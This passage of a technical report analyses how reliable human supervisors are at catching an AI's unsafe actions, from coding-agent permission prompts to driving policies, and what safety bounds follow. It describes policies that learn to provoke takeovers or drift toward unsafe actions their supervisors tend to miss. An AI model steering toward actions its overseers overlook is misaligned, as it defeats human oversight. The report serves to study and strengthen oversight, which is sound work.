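In at least one large test, most people missed a dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers rejected it, a miss rate of 0.86. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50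 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support a commercial decision to replace manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers on real projects might be more careful. The article does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it was not, testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. But even a large correction would leave the miss rate far above what a safety guarantee could use.

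Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests in real use. Most of these requests are harmless, so the approval rate is not a miss rate. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a miss rate of 0.86 gives a κ of 0.000086. This rate is low almost entirely because the agent rarely proposes dangerous commands. Without the human reviewer, it would rise only to 0.0001.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these seven. They approved 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they did tell the two kinds apart to some extent.

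Approval rates for individual requests differed widely from the average. Participants approved 20.6% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling, 35.3% of requests to delete an old work timesheet permanently, and 88.2% of requests to call the airport to confirm a flight. Calling the airport is hardly dangerous, so the 88.2% rate is little evidence of how often people approve unsafe actions. The rate for the timesheet is more relevant because permanent deletion is a better example of an unsafe action.

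The rate also varied with the interface. Yan let another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Most chose to have the agent ask each time, and when it asked, participants approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. They approved the deletion 58.6% of the time. The groups are not strictly comparable, because people in the second group saw a request only if their own rules called for it, and some joined after random assignment had ended. Still, a miss rate from one approval screen is weak evidence about another. Participants did not notice the difference, since they reported similar levels of control with every design.

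*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. An unsafe action that looks routine therefore gets the least attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks ordinary whatever the script contains.

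People who are careful with one task can still be careless with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who did not. The behaviour is self-reported, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents, but the results suggest that warning people about past accidents is a poor substitute for testing what they approve.

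### How training changes the rate

Training changes which unsafe actions the policy proposes and when the supervisor has to step in. Without a penalty for takeovers, the policy can benefit from provoking them, because the supervisor drives well after taking over and the learning algorithm credits part of that good driving to the action that led to the takeover.

The effect appeared in experiments with both driving methods, HACO and EGPO. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty from HACO (see the first section), its policy headed for the edge of the road and never reached its destination alone. That was a single run, but Peng and colleagues found the same behaviour in EGPO, repeating every experiment five times. Without the penalty, takeovers became extremely frequent, and the policy completed no trips alone in any run.

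Such a policy can also raise the operator's error rate, because it causes takeovers to happen at the edge of the road. If a rescue there is harder than ordinary driving, the error rate at takeover rises even though the operator's skill hasn't changed. A rate measured while the operator drove alone would not reveal this increase.

A penalty for takeovers removes the reward for provoking them. It encourages the policy to choose safe actions, but it equally encourages unsafe actions that the supervisor does not notice, because neither triggers the penalty. HACO never gives the learning algorithm information about collisions, and EGPO's reward covers only progress along the road and arrival, so neither method directly penalises a collision that the supervisor failed to prevent.

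The figures can mislead. Suppose, for example, that the vehicle behaves unsafely in two ways. It sometimes steers towards the verge, which the supervisor misses 1% of the time, and it sometimes follows the car ahead too closely, which the supervisor misses half the time. Following closely gets the vehicle to its destination sooner. The table shows what training with a takeover penalty might do while the supervisor's miss rate for each behaviour stays the same.

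| On steps when the learned policy is driving | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of steering towards the verge | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Probability of following too closely | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Takeovers for unsafe proposals, per 1,000 steps | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Miss rate | 5.9% | 41% |
| Missed-intervention rate κ | 0.0006 | 0.0020 |

Takeovers fall by about 70%, and the policy makes half as many unsafe proposals. But κ more than triples, because most of the remaining unsafe proposals are of the kind the supervisor tends to miss. A team that tracked only takeovers would miss this increase and think training was going well.

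Late interventions cause a different problem. Suppose the policy accelerates towards a lorry, then corrects itself and starts to brake before the supervisor takes over. A fixed penalty for each takeover punishes the braking. When Li and colleagues used such a penalty, the policy learned to stay at its starting point. They attribute this to mistimed interventions. EGPO, in which a trained expert checks every action instantly, supports their explanation, because its policy completed 79% of test trips even with no reward except a count of interventions. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

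HACO's solution is to compare the policy's action $a_n$ with the supervisor's action $a_h$ at the first step of each takeover:

$$C=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The penalty C is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A policy that is already braking when the supervisor brakes incurs no penalty, so the method no longer penalizes the correction. But the earlier acceleration also goes unpenalized, because C depends only on the actions at the moment of takeover. C also doesn't depend on how strong the actions are. If the policy brakes at a tenth of full force and the supervisor brakes fully, with no steering from either, C is 0 even though the policy's braking might have led to a crash. Another part of HACO still trains the policy toward the supervisor's action, which should reduce this weakness but is not guaranteed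 to eliminate it.

The supervisor's habits matter too. Li and colleagues asked supervisors to intervene rarely and drive for a long stretch each time. The resulting policy completed about 40% of test trips, compared with 83% in the main experiment. Frequent, short takeovers seem to train a better policy, but they require more of the supervisor's attention.

The quality of the supervisor affects both the errors during training and the resulting policy. In EGPO, experts with success rates of 60% and 30%, compared with the main expert's 86%, allowed more violations during training and produced a policy that earned less reward. Peng and colleagues suspect that an immature expert intervenes chaotically and confuses the learner. EGPO's expert both drives and judges the learner's actions, and a weaker one does both worse, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. With a human, the harm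 could compound. If a poor supervisor misses unsafe proposals twice as often and also trains a policy that makes them twice as often, κ is four times as high.

### Ways to support the assumption

Training for supervisors has to cover the states in which takeovers happen. In the example with hard states, the operator errs in 18% of takeovers. To lower this to 1%, the error rate in hard states would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.05. More practice in ordinary traffic would barely help, since ordinary states account for less than 0.0001 of the 0.18 error rate. The practice should include the policy's typical mistakes, and the test afterwards should include hazards that the supervisor has not rehearsed.

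Limits on shift length address fatigue, but if detection drops within half an hour, even a one-hour limit like HACO's leaves the operator tired for the second half. A guarantee should use the miss rate from the last minutes of a permitted shift rather than the shift average. Xiao and colleagues describe systems that look for signs of overload, fatigue or stress in data from wearable sensors. Such systems could be used to end a shift early. Short shifts don't help if a supervisor is unreliable even when fresh. The testers in Anthropic's study missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

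The automation can also request help, so the supervisor doesn't have to spot every hazard, but the request has to come early enough. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. The paper calls this "available takeover time", but the figure makes sense only as the time that drivers use, because the time available grows by the full second. On that reading, a warning of 10 seconds instead of 4 leaves the driver with 4.2 to 4.8 more seconds after taking over. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, as *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* warns. A longer warning also requires the automation to recognise the problem earlier. In the Delft study, requests came 7 seconds before a collision, which at 80 km/h means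 recognising the problem 156 metres away.

Requests can also make people less watchful when no request comes. Suppose a supervisor without requests misses 10% of unsafe proposals. A new system flags 90% of them, and the supervisor misses only 2% of those. If the miss rate for unflagged proposals rises to 30%, the overall rate falls to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 4.8%. If it rises to 90%, the overall rate rises to 10.8%. A trial should therefore include unsafe proposals that the system fails to flag.

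The hazards that an automatic check misses may also be the ones that people find hardest. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check let through 116 of the dangerous commands. Human testers had rejected only 6 of those, although at their overall rate they would have caught about 16. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore have underestimated how often both the testers and the check failed.

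People might pay more attention to requests if there were fewer of them. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that every commercially used method of reducing requests in software either lets the agent do more unchecked or relies on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. For the guarantee, every action that no longer triggers a request has a miss rate of 1 unless the sandbox contains it.

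Slower driving gives the supervisor more time and makes more states recoverable. If a hazard becomes visible 60 metres ahead, a driver at 80 km/h has 1.3 seconds to start braking. At 40 km/h, the driver has 4.7 seconds, because the car covers less ground each second and stops in 8 metres instead of 31. HACO's policy tended to drive slowly because supervisors usually slowed the vehicle to get it out of danger. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it makes the assumption about the supervisor easier to meet while a person is supervising.

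For software agents, the closest equivalent is to make actions reversible. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for a week, someone has time to notice a mistaken approval and restore the file. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for actions that are bounded, observable or reversible.

None of these measures stops training from steering the policy towards actions that the supervisor overlooks. One response is to require κ to hold for every policy that training might produce. If training might produce any policy at all, the worst one always proposes the unsafe action that the supervisor is most likely to miss. With q(s, a) again the probability that the operator blocks action a in state s, κ would then have to satisfy

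$$\kappa\ \ge\ 1-q(s,a)\quad\text{for every unsafe action } a \text{ in every state } s$$

This version is safe against any change in the policy, but it is often too demanding. In the example with the verge and the car ahead, κ would have to be at least 0.5, although the actual rate never exceeded 0.002. An average miss rate over several kinds of unsafe action isn't enough, because training could shift the policy towards the kind the operator misses most often.

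A less demanding approach limits how much the policy can change between measurements. If the new policy is at most M times as likely as the old one to propose any given action in any state, and the operator is as likely as before to block each action, κ rises by at most a factor of M. In the example, the largest increase was fourfold, for following too closely, and κ rose by a factor of 3.4. The designer has both policies and can enforce the limit on M during training. The team still has to check the assumption about the operator, because an operator who comes to trust the new policy may intervene less readily. Before the policy reaches the limit, the team has to freeze it and measure the miss rate again with staged hazards.

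## Extending the bound to a learned policy that acts alone

The EGPO and HACO bounds no longer apply once the learned policy drives without a supervisor, because neither theorem limits how often the policy proposes an unsafe action. Suppose it proposes one at one step in ten and the supervisor catches every case. Then κ is zero, and with ε = 0.001 the bound on V in training is 0.1. If the policy then drives alone and takes unsafe actions at the same rate, V is 10.

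HACO's training doesn't automatically close this gap. Li and colleagues' algorithm estimates the value of each action from driving that the human and the policy produced together, so the estimate describes the pair, not the policy alone. Even though training penalized takeovers, the trained policy averaged 0.79 violations a trip on its own, compared with the human's 0.16.

A theorem that extends a human error rate to the policy needs a further condition linking the policy's actions to the human's. The condition may be that the policy copies the human closely, needs few takeovers, chooses among actions that a human might take, or asks a human when it is unsure.

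### Copying the operator

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains the policy to predict the operator's actions from recordings of the operator driving. The deviation rate ρ is the probability that the policy's action differs from the operator's, averaged over the states in the operator's own trips. The examples use ρ = 0.001 and trips of T = 1,000 steps, so the policy deviates about once a trip.

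Even a safe deviation can put the car in a position that the operator never gets into, such as slightly too close to the verge. The recordings contain no examples of how to drive from there, so in the worst case the policy fails at every remaining step. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the expected number of failures per trip is at most the operator's own plus T²ρ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe T²ρ as a limit on an error rate in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), but it has to be a count. Here it equals 1,000, the number of steps in the trip, so the bound rules nothing out. The formula overstates the danger, but a policy that deviates with probability 0.001 at each step and fails at every step from then on still averages 368 failures a trip.

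Interactive correction extends the training data to the states that the learned policy gets into. In DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learned policy drives, the operator supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reached, and the policy trains on these answers before driving again. The performance-difference lemma shows why this helps. With the learned policy in place of the combined policy, the lemma adds up the extra risk of each action in the states that the learned policy itself visits. Let ρ now be the deviation rate in those states. Let u be the most that one deviation can add to the expected number of future failures if the operator drives from the next step. Then

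$$F_n\le F_h+T\rho\,u$$

where $F_n$ and $F_h$ are the expected failures per trip of the learned policy and of the operator driving alone. With ρ = 0.001, the policy adds at most one failure a trip if u is 1, and 0.05 if u is 0.05.

The linear bound, unlike the quadratic one, requires the operator to be able to rescue the car from wherever the policy takes it. Cohen and colleagues call this condition approximate recoverability in their account of Ross and Bagnell's linear result. If a single deviation can lead to a state from which even the operator would fail at every remaining step, u is close to 1,000 and the bound is quadratic again.

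DAgger also needs a great deal of the operator's time. According to Cohen and colleagues, the number of observations grows with T² and with the logarithm of the required confidence. For 1,000 steps and 95% confidence, that is about three million observations, or 83 hours at 10 a second, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. On a road, the policy would make its mistakes in real traffic while collecting these observations. The variant Human-Gated DAgger lets the person take over instead, but it trains only on the steps when the person is in control, so the deviation rate on all the other steps remains unmeasured.

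Plain imitation can avoid the quadratic term if a trip ends at its first failure. If the operator and the policy drive identical cars in identical traffic, the cars stay in the same states until the policy first deviates, which happens during a trip with probability at most Tρ. The policy's chance of failing in a trip is therefore at most the operator's chance plus Tρ. With ρ = 0.001 this bound is still useless, because Tρ is 1. To add no more than 1 percentage point to the operator's chance of failure, ρ can be at most 0.00001, the same limit as for ε + κ in the earlier sections.

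*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) develops this idea into a general theory. It analyses policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to what the operator did. Longer trips then need not require more recorded trips, provided that the total cost of a trip has a fixed limit, the set of candidate policies contains the operator's, and that set is not too complex.

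In the simplest case, suppose the operator always acts the same way in a given state and one of a million candidate policies matches the operator exactly. A candidate that would deviate in more than 1% of trips has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of matching the operator throughout n recorded trips. After 1,673 trips, or about 46 hours of driving, the chance that any such candidate still matches is at most 5%. An engineer can then pick any policy that matches all the recordings. But a neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, and the same calculation would require 1.1 billion trips. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest, but with fewer trips this calculation no longer provides the guarantee.

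Real operators also don't always act the same way in the same state. If the operator behind a slowing lorry brakes nine times out of ten and changes lane otherwise, a policy that always brakes deviates 10% of the time in that state, although both choices may be safe. For such operators, ρ should be half the sum of the absolute differences between the operator's and the policy's action probabilities. A policy that also changes lane one time in ten then has a deviation of zero.

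### Needing few takeovers

A supervised car whose supervisor never takes over is already driving alone. If takeovers are rare, the states it visits should therefore resemble those it would visit without a supervisor. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* makes this precise for its method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), in which a trained teacher policy takes the operator's place:

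$$\lVert d_b-d_n\rVert_1\le\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\lVert\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1$$

The left side is the *state mismatch*, the total difference between how often the combined policy and the learned policy alone visit each state. It ranges from 0 for identical driving to 2 when the two policies visit no states in common. The right side contains the average difference between the teacher's and the learned policy's action probabilities, on the same scale. The factor β is the weighted intervention rate, the share of that difference that arises while the teacher is in control.

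Suppose the average difference is 0.01 and β is 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the mismatch is at most 99 × 0.002 = 0.198. A teacher who controls one step in 1,000 and always does something the learned policy would never do would also give a product of 0.002. Li and colleagues' supervisors controlled about 28% of steps. At that rate, the bound is below its trivial value of 2 only if the two policies differ by less than 0.07 on average during takeovers. But people usually take over because they want to do something quite different.

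The theorem holds whether or not the teacher is safe. It averages the difference between the teacher and the learned policy over the states that the combined policy visits, which an engineer can record in training. The two need not agree everywhere, since a difference adds nothing to the average in states where the teacher leaves the learned policy in control. An engineer can't measure a human supervisor's action probabilities directly, but can assume the worst and set the difference to its maximum of 2 at every step under human control.

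Similar states don't guarantee safety. If the supervisor is asleep, β and the mismatch are both zero, but the car crashes as often as it would without a supervisor. A bound for the policy alone therefore has to start from the failure count under supervision and add the effect of removing the supervisor. *Guarded Policy Optimization* bounds that effect for reward, in its proof of a companion theorem, by dividing the product by (1 − γ)². Applied to failures, this gives 10,000 × 0.002 = 20, which is large given that takeovers occur at only one step in 1,000.

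If trips end at the first failure, comparing two identical cars gives a much smaller figure. The supervised and unsupervised cars drive identically until the first takeover, after which the unsupervised car can fail at most once. The extra V is therefore at most the discounted number of takeover steps, which is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If ε + κ is 0.00001, supervised driving contributes 0.001 to the bound, so takeovers account for nearly all of it.

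The same comparison leads to a practical test. For a whole trip,

$$\Pr(\text{failure alone})\le\Pr(\text{failure or takeover under supervision})$$

A team can freeze the policy, let it drive under supervision and count every takeover as a failure, whether or not it was needed. If 299 trips pass without a takeover or failure, the 95% upper limit on the policy's failure rate when driving alone is 1% per trip. The test takes 8.3 hours and needs no assumed ε or κ, because the policy drove alone on every one of those trips. The result covers only that version of the policy and the kind of traffic in the test. The test also can't work for a policy if operators still take over on most trips, even if they never need to.

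### Choosing among human-like actions

Copying an operator limits the policy to the operator's level of skill. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers*, a paper from 2016, describes a compromise between copying a person and optimising freely. The system draws possible actions from a distribution of what a human might do, ranks them by a score such as progress towards the destination, and picks at random from the best fraction q. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

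$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[c]$$

With q = 0.1, an expected cost of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.01. Suppose one of 1,000 human-like actions is unsafe because it follows the car ahead too closely. Following closely saves time, so that action is likely to be among the 100 with the best scores, in which case the system picks it with probability 1/100. If the score were unrelated to safety, the probability would stay near 1/1,000. The bound holds in both cases, and the designer doesn't need to identify the unsafe action. The repaired version of EGPO's test in an earlier section uses the same inequality, with η in place of q.

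For a single decision, the human has to be safe only on average over the actions they might take, so the guarantee depends heavily on what counts as one decision. If the system picks one plan for a whole trip, and human plans fail in 0.1% of trips, its own plans fail in at most 1%. If it picks afresh at every step, it can reach states that a human driver would rarely see, and an average over human trips no longer limits the cost there. The human's error rate then has to be at most 0.001 in *every* state the car can reach. Even then, the system's error rate of 0.01 per step allows a V of 1.0 and a failure on practically every trip. To keep the failure rate to 1% of trips with q = 0.1, the human's error rate would have to be about 0.000001 in every state.

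A system that optimises using a model of the human also multiplies the model's errors. If the model's probabilities differ from the human's by 0.001 in total, the model may choose unsafe actions with probability 0.002 instead of 0.001. If the system then picks from the best tenth of the model's actions, the limit is 0.02 instead of 0.01. So an error too small to matter when the system only copies the human can matter when it optimises.

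### Asking a mentor

Some theorems cover a system that never stops learning and can always ask a human, whom the papers call a demonstrator, advisor or mentor. They show that its requests become rare, so it acts alone most of the time. The mentor must still stay on call, and when the system asks, it must wait for the answer before acting. A car that makes 10 decisions a second can't wait 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in the review of automated driving, so these results suit tasks that can pause for an answer.

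Without a human to ask, no general guarantee is possible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward at every step, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state from which the system never earns a reward again. If the system doesn't know which action is which, it has to risk the trap to find out.

Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner keeps a list of candidate models of the mentor, weighted by how well each has predicted the mentor so far. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it, and otherwise asks the mentor to choose. Suppose one candidate assigns probability 0.9 to the mentor braking behind the lorry and 0.1 to changing lane, while another assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The learner brakes with probability 0.7, changes lane with probability 0.1, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability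 of 0.2. As the candidates come to agree, it asks less often.

The mentor doesn't have to be safe in every state. The theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the system in terms of its probability if the mentor acted the whole time. The mentor's policy may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far, which allows for fatigue. But the list of candidate policies has to contain the mentor's exact policy. Cohen and colleagues also assume *fairness*: neither the mentor nor the environment responds differently depending on who chose the earlier actions. A supervisor whose attention drifts while the machine drives violates this assumption.

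The guarantee is also extremely weak numerically. Suppose there are three possible actions, the true model has an initial weight of 0.01, and the settings keep it among the leading candidates with probability 0.99. For a trip of 1,000 steps, the bound on the bad event's probability falls below 1 only if the mentor's own probability of causing the event is below about 10 to the power of −8,400,000. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the initial weight is disappointing and don't know whether a better proof exists. In their toy example, in which an imitator recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, the system did far better than the bound guarantees. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit.

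Kosoy compares the system with the best possible policy instead of the advisor's, so the system can outperform the advisor. This requires that, in every state, the advisor never takes an action that lowers the best result still achievable in the long run, and takes a long-term optimal action with more than some minimum probability. Kosoy calls that minimum ε, but it is a lower bound on the probability of good actions and is unrelated to the operator error rate. As this report uses the term, the advisor's error rate must be exactly zero.

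An advisor can in principle meet this condition, even for a car one metre from a wall. When a crash is already certain, no action lowers the best achievable result further, so the advisor makes no error. But an advisor who enters a trap even once in a billion decisions fails the condition. The system learns by ruling out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never have done what they just did, so a single mistake can make the system rule out the true hypothesis and start to treat a dangerous action as safe.

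Kosoy bounds the policy's loss compared with the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − γ, so planning 10,000 times further ahead reduces it tenfold, while the number of requests grows about tenfold. The bound also contains an unspecified constant. With a constant of 1, ten hypotheses, three actions and an advisor that takes an optimal action more than half the time, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require a horizon of at least 115 billion steps, or about 365 years at 10 steps a second. The theorem also requires the numbers of states and hypotheses to be finite.

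The guarantee in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares the system with a mentor on the same inputs. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 on everything the system encounters, the system's own probability approaches 0.99 as the time horizon grows. The mentor must therefore be as safe as the task requires. The mentor may be suboptimal, and even unsafe in some states, but when those states come up they lower the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe, and with it the probability guaranteed for the system.

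The mentor's policy must meet three conditions. It must be fixed, meaning the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. It must belong to a known class that a program could learn from examples if mistakes were harmless. And an action the mentor recommends in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one, an assumption called *local generalization* in the paper. A person who slips at random violates the first condition, because they may answer the same input differently each time.

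The restriction to a learnable class is necessary. Plaut and colleagues prove that without it, any system whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfect. Their construction divides the possible inputs into many sections and sets the right action in each one independently. The system can't use an answer from one section to work out the right action in another, so if it seldom asks, it has to guess in most of them.

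With a learnable class, the system mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows that the expected number of extra failures is at most the product of three quantities. Suppose that reusing the mentor's answer from a state one unit away adds at most 0.01 to the chance of failure, that the system asks whenever the distance exceeds 0.1, and that the learning algorithm disagrees with the mentor ten times. The system then adds at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01 expected failures to the mentor's own.

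The drawback is that the number of questions grows almost in proportion to the time horizon when a state consists of many measurements, because the mentor has to cover every region of the space. With HACO's 240 distance readings, the formula's leading factor still allows a question on about 96% of steps over a billion steps, or more than three years of continuous driving. The system also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which the follow-up paper acknowledges is like assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

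The follow-up paper also changes the comparison by running the mentor and the system separately from the same starting point, so getting into situations that the mentor would have avoided counts against the system. The system's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that becomes negligible per step. If reward stops after a crash, this limits how much driving time the system loses by crashing earlier than the mentor would.

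If a human has a fixed error rate, a limit over an unbounded horizon guarantees very little. A mentor who causes a catastrophe with probability 0.00001 at each step has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, but only about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million, so a policy can easily match that mentor over a million steps without being safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without an almost perfectly safe mentor. An engineer who relies on such a theorem should therefore fix the horizon first and check the mentor's chance of failure over that period.

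### Safe in every state or only on average

The results differ in where the human has to be safe and in what else they assume.

| Result | Where the human has to be safe | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | On average over the human's own trips | A very low deviation rate in the human's states |
| Imitation with interactive correction | On average over the human's own trips | A human who can recover from the policy's deviations |
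| TS2C's state mismatch, plus a bound on supervised failures | On average over supervised trips | Very few takeovers |
| Quantilization, one choice per trip | On average over human plans | An accurate distribution of human plans |
| Quantilization at every step | In every state the system can reach | An accurate distribution of human actions |
| Cohen and colleagues | On average over runs in which the human acts throughout | The human's exact policy on the list, and fairness |
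| Kosoy | In every state, without exception | A minimum probability of optimal actions |
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | On average over the inputs the system meets | A fixed, learnable policy and local generalization |
| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues | On average over the human's own runs | The same, with local generalization for the environment's dynamics |

Kosoy's theorem does not apply to the supervisor from the earlier sections, who errs in half of all emergencies and never otherwise. Quantilization at every step allows the system to fail in every emergency. Plain imitation remains possible, because emergencies are rare in the supervisor's own driving. In the comparison by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the mentor is judged on the same inputs as the system, so a system that gets into ten times as many emergencies also makes the mentor's record worse. The system can then match the mentor and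 still crash far more often than the mentor would have if driving.

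## Letting a value estimate decide who acts

If a supervisor errs in half of all emergencies, a small uniform ε does not hold. When nobody better is available, the designer can have a fixed rule, instead of the supervisor, choose between the operator's action and the learned policy's. The rule uses a *value estimate*, which predicts the total reward that will follow an action. Three methods published between 2023 and 2025 work this way. Their theorems assume an accurate value estimate but no limit on the operator's error rate.

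Most of these theorems bound the *return* J, the expected total reward with later rewards discounted by powers of γ. With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns one unit of reward at every step has a return of 100.

### Allowing any action that costs little

In TS2C, the method from *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, a trained teacher policy plays the operator. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the return if the vehicle takes action a in state s and the operator drives from the next step. The operator takes over when the learned policy's proposals are worse on average than the operator's own by more than a threshold θ:

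$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}[Q_h(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)}[Q_h(s,a)]>\theta$$

(The paper writes ε for the threshold, which here would clash with the operator error rate.)

Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle. The operator would stay there, but the learned policy proposes to overtake. EGPO allows an action only if the operator is likely enough to choose it, so the car never overtakes. TS2C allows overtaking unless its estimated return is more than θ below that of staying behind.

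The performance-difference lemma turns this rule into a bound. A step on which the operator acts loses nothing compared with the operator driving alone, and a step on which the learned policy acts loses at most θ on average. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

$$J_b\ge J_h-\frac{\theta}{1-\gamma}$$

With θ = 0.01, sharing control costs at most one unit of return.

The theorem in the paper's main text is false because it multiplies the last term by 1 − β, where β is the weighted intervention rate from the previous section. Suppose the two policies differ by only 0.1 on 90% of steps, each of which adds the full θ to the loss, and the operator takes over on the other 10%, where the policies differ by the maximum of 2. Then β is 0.69 and the printed bound on the loss is 0.31θ/(1 − γ), but the actual loss is 0.9θ/(1 − γ). The appendix correctly states the theorem without the extra factor.

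To cover safety, TS2C subtracts a penalty w from the reward for every unsafe action. (The paper calls it η.) Applying the return bound to this combined reward and rearranging gives

$$V_b\le V_h+\frac{\theta}{w(1-\gamma)}+\frac{J_b-J_h}{w}$$

where $V_b$ and $V_h$ are again the failure counts of the combined policy and of the operator alone, and J counts only the reward without the penalty. The appendix defines the combined reward with a plus sign, which would reverse the inequality, but the minus sign in the main text gives the stated result.

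With w = 10 and θ = 0.001, the second term is 0.01. If the combined policy earns the same reward as the operator, the bound is 0.11 for an operator who errs at one step in 1,000 and 10.01 for one who errs at one step in ten. If the combined policy earns five more units of reward than the operator, both bounds rise by 0.5. A larger penalty shrinks the second and third terms but does not change $V_h$. A poor operator therefore weakens the guarantee just as before, although the paper's abstract claims a safety guarantee "without being affected by the teacher's own performance".

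In experiments in the MetaDrive driving simulator, TS2C had a lower training cost than EGPO and one other method with teachers of high, medium and low skill, and its learned policy outperformed the weaker teachers. TS2C therefore makes better use of a poor teacher than those two methods, but the results don't show that the teacher's skill has no effect on safety.

Because the rule compares averages, it can allow a rare but very bad proposal. TS2C's experiments used a threshold of 1.2. If a crash lowers the return by 100 units and the learned policy otherwise drives as well as the operator, the policy can propose that crash with probability up to 0.012 without triggering a takeover. With γ = 0.99, the same threshold allows the return to fall 120 units below the operator's.

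The theorems also assume that the system has the exact $Q_h$. TS2C estimates it with ten neural networks trained on 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving, or about 83 minutes at 10 steps a second. The teacher also takes over if the networks' estimates differ too much, which is a sign of an unfamiliar situation. If the estimated difference between the two policies can be wrong by up to e, an action that passes the test can lower the value by θ + e, and the loss of return can reach (θ + e)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 at every step can add 1 to that loss.

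Collecting the data is itself risky, and the cost bound does not cover it. During collection, TS2C adds random noise to the teacher's actions so that the networks train on more varied states. Nobody could do that to a person driving on a public road.

### Overruling the pilot only if every goal agrees

In Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), the system by McMahan and colleagues from the first section, the copilot overrules the human pilot only if its action $a_c$ beats the pilot's action $a_p$ for every possible goal g:

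$$Q_e(s,a_c\mid g)>Q_e(s,a_p\mid g)\quad\text{for every goal } g$$

Here $Q_e$ is the return if an expert takes over from the next step. The expert is a policy trained in simulation, and it never controls the machine in use. The rule suits safety because a crash is bad whatever the pilot's goal, so the copilot can prevent one without guessing that goal.

The theorem's two cases, that a near-optimal pilot loses nothing by the assistance and that a very poor pilot with assistance does at least as well as the copilot alone, come from a pair of more general bounds:

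$$J_b\ge J_h-\beta R\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}D\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_b\ge J_c-(1-\beta)R\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}D$$

$J_c$ is the copilot's return, R is the range of the reward at one step, and D is the average difference between the pilot's and the copilot's action probabilities, which lies between 0 and 2. The weighted intervention rate β now measures the copilot's interventions.

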